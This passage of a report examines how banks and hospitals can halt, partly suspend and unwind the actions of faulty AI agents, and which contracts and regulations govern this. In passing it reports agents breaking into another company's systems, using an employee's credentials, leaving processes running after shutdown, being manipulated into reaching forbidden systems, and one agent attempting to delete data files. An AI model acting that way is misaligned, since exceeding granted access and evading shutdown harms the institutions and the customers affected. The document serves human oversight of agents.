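
Moving from a ten-second cancellation to a live check saves less than £2,000. The ten minutes of detection and decision already account for almost all the exposure, so the bank would gain more by shortening them. An automatic trigger that removes the four-minute decision would reduce the total to about 247 payouts, or £62,000.

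If the payment firm also empties its queue as soon as the ten-second cancellation takes effect, it stops 120 of the 407 payouts and sends about £72,000 instead of £102,000.

These amounts are the total value of the payouts, not the bank's loss. One in ten loans is unsound, so about £25,000 of the £250,000 is at risk, or £10,000 of the £102,000. The formula also assumes a steady stream of similar actions, so it is of little use for an agent that can sell an entire investment portfolio in one order. For such an agent, the bank needs a limit on the order itself.

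### Stopping part of the agent's work

The bank often doesn't need to stop everything:

| Measure | What continues | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Work already passed to others | The cause is unknown or the agent seems hijacked | Interrupts every customer |
| Read-only mode | Reading applications, collecting documents, preparing decisions | The agent's actions are wrong but its access to data is not the problem | A hijacked agent can still leak data if it can send messages |
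| Lower limits | The same work, in smaller amounts or more slowly | The fault is rare or uncertain | Some bad actions still go through |
| Suspending one counterparty | Work with everyone else | The fault involves one known company or payee | The counterparty may return under another name |

For the faulty update, read-only mode would be a sensible first step, because staff know that the agent is paying the wrong people but not why. The agent can keep collecting payslips without making payments, so applicants don't have to start again later.

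Lowering a limit helps only if the limit constrains the fault. Reducing the largest loan from £500 to £400 would have little effect on a fault that mostly produces £250 loans. Reducing the rate from 40 payouts a minute to 4 would cut unsound lending from £1,000 a minute to £100, but would create a long queue of applicants.

Once the bank knows that the agent misreads one bureau's code, it can suspend the agent's use of that bureau. If the bank uses a second bureau for a third of its applications, those can still go ahead. Suspending a customer's assistant is less reliable, because an assistant without a verified identity can return under a new name.

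A halt also doesn't have to be permanent. Surapani and colleagues describe a system with four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspending an agent removes its access but keeps its identity and records, which the bank needs for its investigation. They recommend revoking access after events such as a leaked credential, a detected prompt injection or a change of model, and when the agent finishes its task. An attacker could otherwise use a valid token that the agent no longer needs.

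### Legal duties to be able to stop

The clearest legal duty to be able to stop automated activity applies to trading. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the EU technical standard on algorithmic trading, requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality". The firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses, including orders from its traders and, where applicable, its clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

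This duty covers orders still waiting at an exchange as well as the software that sent them. An investment firm that switched off its algorithm but left 120 orders waiting would not have met it. The duty does not cover orders that have already been filled. It also does not apply to lending. If it did, a bank would need a way to cancel its payouts at the payment firm.

The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. It does not expressly require an emergency switch. The SEC applied the rule to Knight Capital, whose account limit could not stop orders.

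A broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, even when a client or software vendor generates the orders. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A bank whose vendor runs both the agent and its spending limits would fail such a test. The bank can buy the software for the limits, but only its own staff should be able to change the limits.

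The EU AI Act's duty is broader and vaguer. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. The vendor could argue that an agent is safe once it has stopped issuing orders, while the bank would object that earlier orders are still in the queue.

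Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system, here the bank, to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Discriminatory refusals would probably count as such a risk. A fault that only costs the bank money might not, so the bank could pay out £60,000 an hour in unsound loans with no duty under this article to stop. Both articles apply to the lending agent only from December 2027.

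### Halting a whole market

Exchanges have long stopped trading when prices fall too quickly. In the United States, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 index during a day normally halts share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These *circuit breakers* work without anyone having to find out who caused the fall, so they would also work if AI agents caused it.

The Bank of England is studying whether agents need anything more. In her June speech, Breeden described experiments with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The experiments simulate markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead many agents to buy or sell together. The work could also explore market-wide kill switches, which she mentioned but did not propose.

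Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited for now, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee was concerned that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that firms and regulators would have less time to react, even if every agent worked as intended.

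A halt would be harder to design if thousands of assistants moved their users' savings to a bank that pays more interest. Each transfer would be legitimate, the customers may need their money, and there is no single exchange to close. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, along with circuit breakers that first slow agents down and pause the whole system only as a last resort. A one-hour delay would give a bank time to raise cash without refusing anyone, but it would also hold up urgent transfers.

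*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, argues that agents increasingly depend on companies such as Visa, Stripe and the messaging network SWIFT. Withdrawing agents' access to these services could therefore work as a kill switch that would stop payments wherever the agents run. But a network can stop only the agents it recognises, and an agent that pays with its user's ordinary card details looks like the user.

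Members of the AI consortium run by the Bank of England and the FCA worried in February that kill switches could accidentally disrupt critical functions. An order to stop every agent at every bank, for example, might stop fraud checks along with the faulty trading.

### What US banks have changed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. As of late 2026, none of the banks had suffered such an incident, according to unnamed banking and industry sources cited by Hindustan Times.

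The changes mostly reduce what an agent could do before anyone stops it. Banks are limiting how long their internal agents can work and how much the agents can do. They are also restricting the agents' credentials, separating the agents from critical systems, and preventing them from accessing passwords and activity records. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions.

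Banks are also reviewing their kill switches, according to four sources. They want to be able to disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and find any processes it has created, which would otherwise keep running. They are studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials. Cancelling the agent's own token would not end a session under the employee's name.

These reports are plausible because they agree with the banks' public statements about outside agents, but several details come from a single source. The reports describe reviews and restrictions but not results.

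### Whether anyone tests the stop

There is little evidence that institutions have tested their mechanisms for stopping agents. One source told Hindustan Times that banks were testing backup processes for when an agent is shut down, which is different from timing the shutdown itself.

The best available figure comes from a May 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, cited by Stephen T. Asked where their institution was least prepared for AI risks, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and another 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. The survey measures how prepared respondents think their institutions are, and those who chose other answers may also work at banks with untested kill switches.

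Stephen T wants institutions to treat deactivation like disaster recovery, by setting a target time between the decision to deactivate an agent and its complete loss of access, and running regular exercises to check that they can meet it. The target should cover the agent's sessions, tools and credentials, and those of any agents it delegated work to. EU trading firms already have a comparable duty under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which requires them to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and to test their business continuity arrangements every year.

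A useful drill would have a test agent send £1 orders to a test account at the payment firm while a document agent works for it at another company. An employee who doesn't know the date in advance would order a halt at night, and the bank would record when each company last accepted an action from the agents.

Suppose the bank's gateway closes after 2 seconds, the payment firm empties its queue after 4 minutes, and the document agent keeps reading income records for 15 minutes until its token expires. The bank's shutdown time is 15 minutes, but the bank would have recorded 2 seconds if it had timed only its own gateway.

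## Reversing completed actions and keeping the service running

The bank's halt of the lending agent at 10:25 prevents further payouts but can't recover the 880 already sent, about 88 of which were unsound. The credit bureau may also soon have a record of each of these debts.

Halting an agent partway through a task can cause a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the task, and the tenant loses the deposit because the application is incomplete. A person could have argued with the agency, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

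Bhatia and Neuman propose that the token authorising an action should also contain the action that compensates for it. For example, someone would have to plan the refund of a deposit before an assistant could pay it. But a token can't create a right to a refund, so the agency receiving the deposit would still have to agree to one in advance. Bhatia and Neuman also suspect that easy, automatic recovery would tempt developers to put less work into preventing errors.

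### Which actions can be undone

Some actions can be cancelled before they take effect. Others need a *compensating action*, which is a new action that makes up for the first, and some can't be undone at all. The same action can pass through all three stages:

| Action | Can be cancelled | Compensating action afterwards | What can't be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | While it is in the queue | The recipient sends the money back | A bill the payer missed in the meantime |
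| Contract | Before the other side accepts, or during a cooling-off period | Both sides agree to end it, or one pays damages | Other buyers the seller turned away |
| Disclosure of patient data | Before the message leaves | The recipient deletes it, and the hospital warns the patient | What someone has read or copied |
| Medical order | Before anyone carries it out | Monitoring, or an antidote if there is one | The drug's effects so far |

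*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in this way before an agent runs, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that nobody can compensate for. The amount of money involved is a poor guide to which actions these are, because a mistaken £500 loan is easier to repair than a mistaken email containing a patient's diagnosis.

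Besides the cooling-off period mentioned earlier, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree in advance on arbitrators and a standard of evidence for disputes over high-value commitments. They warn that such arrangements work only at human speed.

### Unwinding one loan

The usual method for reversing a task with several steps is the *saga*, which database researchers introduced in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a counter-action. If the task fails partway, the software runs the counter-actions for the completed steps. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a strict version in which each step must finish before the next begins, and the counter-actions run in reverse order.

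Suppose the bank wants to unwind the £250 loan it made at 10:08 to a customer with no credit file, and that it has already reported the loan to the bureau:

| Step | Record the bank needs | Counter-action | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the loan account | Account number | Close the account | Nobody's |
| 2. Make the agreement | Signed terms | End the agreement early, without interest | The customer's |
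| 3. Pay out £250 | pay-66120 | Get the £250 back | The customer's |
| 4. Report the loan | The bureau's reference | Correct the entry | The bureau's |

If the bank worked in strict reverse order, it would first delete the bureau's entry, and other lenders checking the file wouldn't see the £250 the customer still owes. A better order is to suspend interest and payment reminders, agree terms with the customer, collect the money, update the bureau and close the account last. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that working backwards isn't enough to make a reversal safe, in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. Their system doesn't undo a step while another that depends on it is still in effect or pending.

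The bank also has to decide who runs the counter-actions. It has just revoked the lending agent's access, and *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any counter-action as a new action that needs its own authorisation, so a recovery team with separate credentials would be the natural choice. The team should take the payment number and amount from the log, not from a language model. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for having a language model choose the counter-action and fill in its details, because the model could invent them.

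Finally, the bank has to reconcile its records with those of the payment firm and the bureau, so that all three agree on which loans the customers received, which they have repaid and which remain open. If the payment firm cancels the 12 unsound payouts that were still in its queue but the bank's reporting software runs as usual that evening, 12 people will have a debt on their credit files for money they never received.

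Few agent systems support any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It recommends linking every outside action to the record that justified it, so that someone who finds a bad record can find everything that followed from it. The bank could then trace the misread code directly to the 100 loans.

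### Counter-actions that fail or happen twice

Suppose the bank agrees to write off £50 of the debt and sends the instruction to its loan system, but no reply arrives. The system may have rejected the instruction, carried it out and lost the reply, or not processed it yet. If the bank sends the instruction again, the customer may get £100 off.

The standard protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique reference that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Zhu and colleagues point out that these keys can expire, after which the receiver may treat the repeat as new. Checking whether the first request worked can also be inconclusive, because "not found" may only mean that the request is still on its way.

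Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on simulated tasks with this kind of uncertainty. The models reached a confirmed, safe completion in 30 of 58 runs when a planning program recommended each next step, and in 9 of 58 without it. In a separate test without language models, the planner completed 28 of 37 cases, as did three simpler methods, so a simpler method may be enough for a bank. But the planner had a list of everything that could go wrong, which a bank dealing with outside companies won't have. Many cases also ended without a confirmed result, and in those a person needs to telephone the other company.

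### Getting back an instant payment

A payment is *final* when the sender can no longer cancel it without someone else's agreement. In a fast-payment system, this happens within seconds. Banks using SEPA Instant, the fast-payment system for euros, have 10 seconds to check a transfer for fraud and carry it out, according to The Paypers' *SEPA Instant becomes the default* (2026). Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send these transfers since October 2025, while electronic money institutions and payment institutions have until 2027.

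A sender can still ask for the money back in two ways, which the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) compares:

| | Recall | Request for recall by the originator |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Duplicate payment, technical problem, fraud | Wrong account number, wrong amount, or no stated reason |
| Time limit | 10 banking business days, or 13 months for fraud | 13 months |
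| Who can agree | The recipient, or the recipient's bank if the law or an agreement allows | The recipient |
| Reply due | Within 15 banking business days | Within 15 banking business days |

If the bank had paid a euro loan twice on Wednesday 7 October, the money would have arrived in ten seconds. The bank would have had until 21 October to start a recall, and the recipient's bank could then have taken until 11 November, five weeks after the payment, to agree or refuse to return the money.

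The unsound loans don't clearly fit any of the grounds for a recall. The right people received the right amounts, and the mistake was the decision to lend. The lending bank could argue that the faulty update was a technical problem, but it would probably have to make a request without a stated reason. The customer has a valid loan agreement and little reason to consent, and if the customer doesn't reply, the customer's bank must refuse the request.

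The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) lists other reasons for a refusal, including a closed account, a legal obstacle and too little money to cover the full amount. In some countries, data protection law prevents the recipient's bank from disclosing that the account is short of funds, so the bank reports only that the customer refused. The lender then can't tell whether the borrower was unwilling to pay or didn't have enough money.

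A recall can also lead to a double refund if the customer has already sent back the £250 in a new transfer. The customer's bank should then reject the recall, but it can do so only if someone notices that the two payments are connected, which is easier if the customer includes the original reference. Since the 2025 rulebook took effect, a bank can send only one recall per transaction, according to *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*, a page by the banking software company Mambu.

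France has a stronger remedy for ordinary, slower SEPA transfers. The banking standards body CFONB (2025) describes a procedure that reverses wrongly sent transfers in bulk by automatically debiting the recipients. It covers only banks' own technical errors, such as sending a batch twice, so a bad lending decision probably wouldn't qualify.

### What a delay buys

Because recalls are so weak, it is much better to catch a payment before it becomes final. A *clearance period* holds each payment for a set time during which someone can still cancel it. In the lending example, the number of payouts that have left by 10:25 depends on the length of the hold:

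| Hold | Payouts sent by 10:25 | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 minutes | 880 | 88 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 60 |
| 25 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 |

The bank took 25 minutes to notice the fault, so a 25-minute hold would have been enough. An hour's hold would have made every borrower wait longer with no further benefit that morning, although it would help with a fault that took longer to notice. SEPA Instant transfers go through within 10 seconds, so the bank would have to hold the payout before ordering the transfer.

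In 2026, India's central bank proposed a one-hour delay on digital payments above 10,000 rupees (roughly $100) to fight fraud, according to The Indian Express' *Why RBI proposes 1-hour delay for digital payments above Rs 10,000*. The payer could cancel within the hour, or skip the delay by explicitly authorising a particular transfer. Transfers above the threshold make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the delay would cover nearly all losses by value without slowing small payments. It would not help victims in the other 55% of cases, who lose about 2,200 rupees each on average, and some of them may be least able to afford it.

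Payments to shops would also remain instant, as NDTV's *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Pause For High-Value UPI Payments* (2026) reports, so the delay wouldn't help a customer whose assistant buys the wrong washing machine. Customers could also choose to skip the delay, and if an agent can do this on a customer's behalf, a hijacked agent can too. In November the central bank published a further draft, under which account holders could name a trusted person to approve transfers within an hour, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026). Banks would also have to offer an emergency stop switch, and the rules would apply from 2027.

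Another approach is to delay payments only after a warning sign. According to Mondaq's *Central Bank Of Malta Issues Notice On Instant Payment Fraud Risk* (2026), Malta's central bank encourages providers of instant payments to wait up to six hours before allowing payments from a newly registered device. It tolerates the same delay after a customer changes a spending limit remotely, if identifiable risks justify it. The bank with the three-minute hold could similarly lengthen it only during the hour after each software update.

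### Data that has already left

A payment can be reversed because the recipient no longer has the money after returning it, but a recipient who returns a file can keep a copy, and nobody can prove that no copy exists.

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical claims. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, partly to protect patients' data, but within weeks a second group claimed to have the data and published samples. The breach affected about 190 million people.

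A deletion request is more useful when the recipient is honest. If a hospital's agent sends a patient's notes to the wrong clinic, the clinic can delete them, check its backups and confirm in writing that nobody passed them on. This stops the notes from spreading, but staff who read them may still remember what they said. The request should also go to any company that processed the message for the clinic, such as the host of the clinic's AI model.

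*Tokenisation* replaces sensitive data with a substitute that is useless elsewhere. These substitutes, called tokens, are different from the access tokens that agents carry. Tokenisation has to be in place before a leak happens. India's consolidated card rules of November 2026 keep the ban on merchants storing real card details for online payments and let customers cancel the substitutes, according to Mint's *RBI consolidates 25 card payment circulars into one framework* (2026). If a shop's agent leaks a substitute number, the customer can get a new one. A hospital can replace a patient's name with a code before it sends a sample to a laboratory, but it can't replace a leaked diagnosis.

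Notification helps people limit the damage themselves, for example by changing a password or watching for fraudulent bills. The GDPR generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, and the organisation must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. HIPAA allows up to 60 days to tell patients. The hospital needs a log of exactly which records its agent sent so that it knows whom to warn.

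### Working without the agent

While the lending agent is halted, people keep applying for loans. The bank can process applications by hand, use a simpler system or switch to another provider.

Manual processing is the most flexible option but by far the slowest. The agent approves 2,400 loans an hour. If an employee needs 15 minutes for each loan, 50 employees can approve only 200 an hour. The bank should therefore reserve manual processing for urgent cases and tell other applicants how long they will have to wait.

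The simpler system could be the points system described earlier. It can handle the full volume, but a person would have to review applicants with no credit file.

A second provider helps only if it doesn't share the part that failed. Two lending agents on the same model host will both stop if the host does, and a second copy of the same agent has the same faults. India now requires non-bank payment operators to keep a disaster recovery site in a different seismic zone, according to NDTV Profit's *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules, Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms* (2026). The second site protects against an earthquake, but if both sites run version 5.2 of the lending agent, both will misread the bureau's code.

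The Change Healthcare attack shows how hard it can be to replace a large provider, although no AI agent was involved. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to contain the attack, which cut many hospitals off from their usual way of billing insurers. Of the nearly 1,000 hospitals the American Hospital Association surveyed that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting treatment authorised. The software for preparing medical claims began to return only after almost four weeks. In the meantime, UnitedHealth lent health providers billions of dollars to keep them operating.

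The backup processes that US banks are testing cover loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to one of Hindustan Times' unnamed sources. No results are public. In a useful exercise, a bank would run the backup for a full day and record how many applications it handled, how long customers waited and how many decisions were wrong.

*Always-On Agents* warns that software that replays unfinished work after a restart can repeat actions that nobody can undo. Before the bank reopens the gateway, it should check every unfinished loan against the payment firm's records and remove any that have already been paid out or that staff have handled by hand. It should also test the repaired agent on saved applications with the code NO_FILE. The agent can then start with a small share of applications while the backup handles the rest.

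### When to keep a faulty agent running

The alternative to a faulty agent is the backup, which also makes mistakes, or nothing at all. Suppose fraudsters attempt to steal £50,000 a day from the bank's customers. A fraud-detection agent normally stops 90% of this, but after a bad update it stops only 60%:

| Choice | Fraud that gets through each day |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty agent | £20,000 |
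| Stop it, with no backup | £50,000 |
| Switch to simple rules that stop 70% | £15,000 |

The bank should keep the faulty agent running until the simple rules are ready, and then switch. This assumes that the agent's only fault is missing fraud. If an attacker controls it, or it has begun to freeze honest customers' accounts, the harm could easily exceed £50,000 a day, and the bank should stop the agent at once.

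Stopping the lending agent is clearly better, even without a backup. On the earlier figures, a halt costs £60 a minute in lost profit, against £300 for the fault.

A hospital has to give more weight to whether it can correct the agent's mistakes. An agent that sorts appointment requests badly can keep working while staff fix its errors, if nobody would otherwise answer the requests. An agent that sometimes orders the wrong dose shouldn't keep sending orders straight to the ward. If the hospital can't manage without it, the agent can draft the orders and a pharmacist can check each one before anyone gives the drug.

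## Contracts and supervisory powers over outside providers

Most of the remedies in the lending example depend on other companies. The payment firm has to empty its queue, the agent vendor has to keep a copy of version 5.2, and the credit bureau has to correct its file. The bank is accountable for the result, but it can make these companies act only through its contracts or with a supervisor's help.

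### Why responsibility stays with the institution

A supervisor can fine a bank, restrict its business or withdraw its licence, but it usually has no such powers over a software vendor. If outsourcing work also transferred responsibility for it, a bank could put its riskiest activities beyond the supervisor's reach. Customers would also be worse off, because their contract is with the bank, not the vendor.

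Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms remain fully responsible for their legal duties, whatever technology they buy from others. Similarly, in the UK, even when regulators oversee a supplier directly, its clients must check it, manage the risk and plan for its failure, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

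A contract can still require the vendor to compensate the bank for a faulty update. But software contracts commonly cap compensation, often at about a year's fees, and a small vendor may not have the money to pay.

### Contract terms for the lending agent

The bank would need terms like these, in which the time limits are only examples:

| What the bank needs | Possible term | What it can't enforce in an emergency |
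|---|---|---|
| Records | Each company supplies its entries for a named loan within two working days, and stops deleting them within an hour of a request | Recovery of a record that a company has already deleted |
| Notice of model changes | The vendor gives ten working days' notice and keeps the previous version ready to run | Notice of an urgent security fix, or of a change that the model host didn't tell the vendor about |
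| Incident warnings | The vendor warns the bank within five minutes of learning of a possible fault | A warning about a fault the vendor hasn't noticed |
| Explanations | The bureau supplies the points behind each score, and the vendor reruns disputed applications | A rerun on a model that the host has withdrawn |
| Stop contact | The payment firm has someone on duty day and night who can empty the queue within two minutes | An answer before the three-minute hold runs out |
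| Subcontractors | The vendor binds the model host to the same terms and asks before changing hosts | Direct help from the model host, which has no contract with the bank |
| Exit | The vendor continues the service for six months after notice and returns the logs in a usable format | Continued service from a bankrupt vendor |

The company behind the customer's assistant is missing from the table because the bank has no contract with it.

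Because agents act quickly, the deadline for a vendor to notify the bank of a fault matters a lot. Suppose another lender tells the vendor about the misread code at 10:03, and the bank's own monitoring has found nothing. With a one-hour deadline, the vendor can wait until 11:03 without breaking the contract, and by then the bank will have approved £63,000 of unsound loans. With a five-minute deadline, the figure is £8,000.

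If the vendor misses the deadline, the usual remedy is a *service credit*, a discount on the next bill. A 10% credit on a monthly fee of £20,000 would be £2,000, which is equal to the amount of unsound lending in two minutes. The bank could also sue, but even an urgent court order takes hours or days.

The bank is therefore better off agreeing in advance on arrangements that work during an incident without anyone's cooperation. The vendor can send its log entries to the bank every hour, so the bank already has them when something goes wrong. The payment firm can give the bank a control to cancel its own queued payouts. If the bank can choose which version of the agent it runs, it can test each update before accepting it. These arrangements cost more, and a vendor may not want to maintain an old version for one client.

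### What DORA adds to the contract

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, sets contract rules for information and communication technology (ICT) services. If the bank makes its EU loans through a subsidiary there, the rules would cover the lending agent and the model it runs on. They probably wouldn't cover the payment firm's transfers, because the European Commission distinguishes regulated financial services from ICT services. But the payment firm must follow DORA in running its own systems.

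Every ICT contract must state where the supplier processes and stores data, how the client gets its data back if the supplier fails, and when the client can end the contract. If an incident affects the service, the supplier must help, for free or at a price agreed beforehand. It must also cooperate with the client's supervisor.

More terms are compulsory when the service supports a *critical or important function*, which broadly means one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. A bank that makes most of its loans through an agent should assume this applies. The supplier must then accept precise performance targets, test its contingency plans, and keep working through a transition period when the client leaves. The client, its chosen auditor and its supervisor get unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier. If an inspection would affect other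 clients' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance.

Delegated Regulation 2025/532 extends these rights down the subcontracting chain. If the model host underpins a critical service, the vendor's contract with the bank must require the host to give the bank and its supervisor the same audit rights that the vendor gives them. The vendor must tell the bank about material changes to its subcontracting and wait for a notice period to end before making them. If the vendor goes ahead despite the bank's objection, the bank can terminate the contract.

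These rules deal better with a vendor's outage than with a change in how its software makes decisions. Moving to another model host would count as a change of subcontractor, but switching to a new model from the same host probably wouldn't. The vendor also has to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. But on the morning of the faulty update, the agent was available and approving 40 loans a minute, so it may have met every target in the contract. The bank needs to add its own clause on changes in how the agent makes decisions.

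The right to terminate is also of little use during an incident, because the bank would lose the vendor's cooperation just when it needs the vendor's records.

Hospitals have a similar basis for their contracts, since HIPAA requires a written agreement with each business associate, and the associate must pass the same restrictions on to subcontractors that handle patient data. In Europe, the GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for a client to allow audits and to get the client's authorisation before hiring a subcontractor. The credit bureau is normally not such a processor because it decides for itself how it uses its files, so the bank would need to negotiate audit rights separately.

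### Who has to report an incident, and when

The legal deadlines for reporting incidents are much slower than an agent:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report within a month of the update |
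| US banking agencies' incident rule of 2021 | Bank to its regulator | Within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred |
| The same US rule | Service provider to its client banks | As soon as possible, if the incident disrupts services for four hours or more |
| GDPR | Data processor to its client | Without undue delay |
| HIPAA | Business associate to the hospital | Within 60 days at most |
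| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for lending | Developer of a high-risk system to the authorities | Within 15 days for most serious incidents |

DORA gives a firm four hours after classifying an incident to report it to its supervisor. In that time, a faulty lending agent could make another 9,600 payouts, worth £2.4 million in total. The report may allow the supervisor to warn other banks, but it doesn't stop the payouts.

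The bank may not have to report the morning's faulty lending under DORA. Unless there has been an intrusion, an incident normally has to meet at least two thresholds to count as major. One of these is a loss of more than €100,000. By 10:25 the bank had paid out about £22,000 on 88 unsound loans. At roughly €1.20 to the pound, the unsound lending would pass €100,000 after about 83 minutes if no borrower repaid anything. It is also debatable whether a misread code counts as an ICT incident, since no system broke down and there was no intrusion.

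UK banks have a broader duty to tell their regulators promptly about anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear. That duty could well cover the faulty update, but it gives the bank no right to information from its vendor. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give the bank the facts it needs for a report well before the bank's own deadline.

### Critical providers in the EU and the UK

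Both the EU and the UK let authorities designate suppliers on which much of the financial system depends and oversee them directly.

| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury, generally on regulators' recommendations |
| Number designated | 19 on the first list, in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five more in November |
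| What authorities can do | Demand information, inspect and make recommendations | Set rules, demand information and give directions |
| Main sanctions | Daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for refusing information or inspections | Public criticism and restrictions on services to financial firms |

An EU provider can reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the provider's service, and the firms would then have to find a replacement.

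In the UK, HM Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*. Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and clients, particularly during a major incident. This gives clients a better chance of an early warning than an ordinary contract does.

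The UK first designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. It then added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and the payments technology company Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither the UK list nor the first EU list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop language models, but they are on the UK list as cloud providers. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* notes that UK oversight covers only the particular services of a designated company that matter to the whole financial sector. If the lending agent's model runs on a designated cloud, the regulators may examine what happens when the cloud fails, but they have no corresponding duty to check whether the model reads the bureau's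 codes correctly.

Leaving out specialist model developers makes some sense, because few UK firms have given agents broad autonomy and many buy models through a cloud company. But authorities choose critical suppliers largely from evidence of existing dependence, so they will tend to designate a developer after firms have built its model into important work. The Treasury calls its designations a rolling programme and expects the total to remain small, according to The Paypers.

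### What supervisors now expect of institutions

The most detailed international guidance is the final version of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices*, from October 2026. It has 12 practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from first assessment to retirement. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them and notes that they are voluntary. The last practice is for institutions to manage their dependence on outside AI providers, taking account of performance, transparency, data quality, supply chain concentration and business continuity.

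The corresponding practice in the Financial Stability Board's June draft focused on the same subjects. DIGIT reports that the Board added material on third-party risks, documentation, transparency and agents. A bank can use the guidance to justify a demand to its vendor, but the vendor does not have to agree.

The final text's advice on approval triggers and oversight of agents is mostly a stricter version of the June draft's. The draft already recommended limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board attributed the change to responses to the draft, institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks that agents bring.

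The final text also recommends forbidding agents from taking some actions, such as those that exceed the bank's risk appetite. According to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos a que un* (2026), banks should train and run agents in secure environments, such as those with no network connection, where an agent can reach only data and tools the bank has already downloaded. If a bank can't isolate an agent this way, it should limit the agent's contact with other systems, networks and agents.

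The lending agent couldn't work in complete isolation, because it needs a fresh bureau report for each applicant and has to order payouts. The bank would have to use the second option and route each permitted connection through its gateway. The Board's case study of a large life insurer shows why this is worthwhile. Testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they weren't permitted to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, as DIGIT reports.

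The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. The regulator generally applies its existing rules to AI, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. The examples therefore help a firm see how the FCA may judge its conduct, but don't give it any new power over a vendor.

In 2026, the main US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. The guidance covers how banks should test the models they use, including those they buy. A US version of the lending bank would apply it to a conventional credit score from the bureau, but not to the agent that misread the bureau's reply. This boundary is awkward because the score and the agent contribute to the same decision.

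Agents are subject to supervision despite the exclusion. Banks must operate safely, and the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties still covers vendors, contracts and subcontractors. However, a bank that wants to validate an agent has to adapt rules written for other models, and an examiner may later disagree with its choices.

### Information, bargaining power and shared systems

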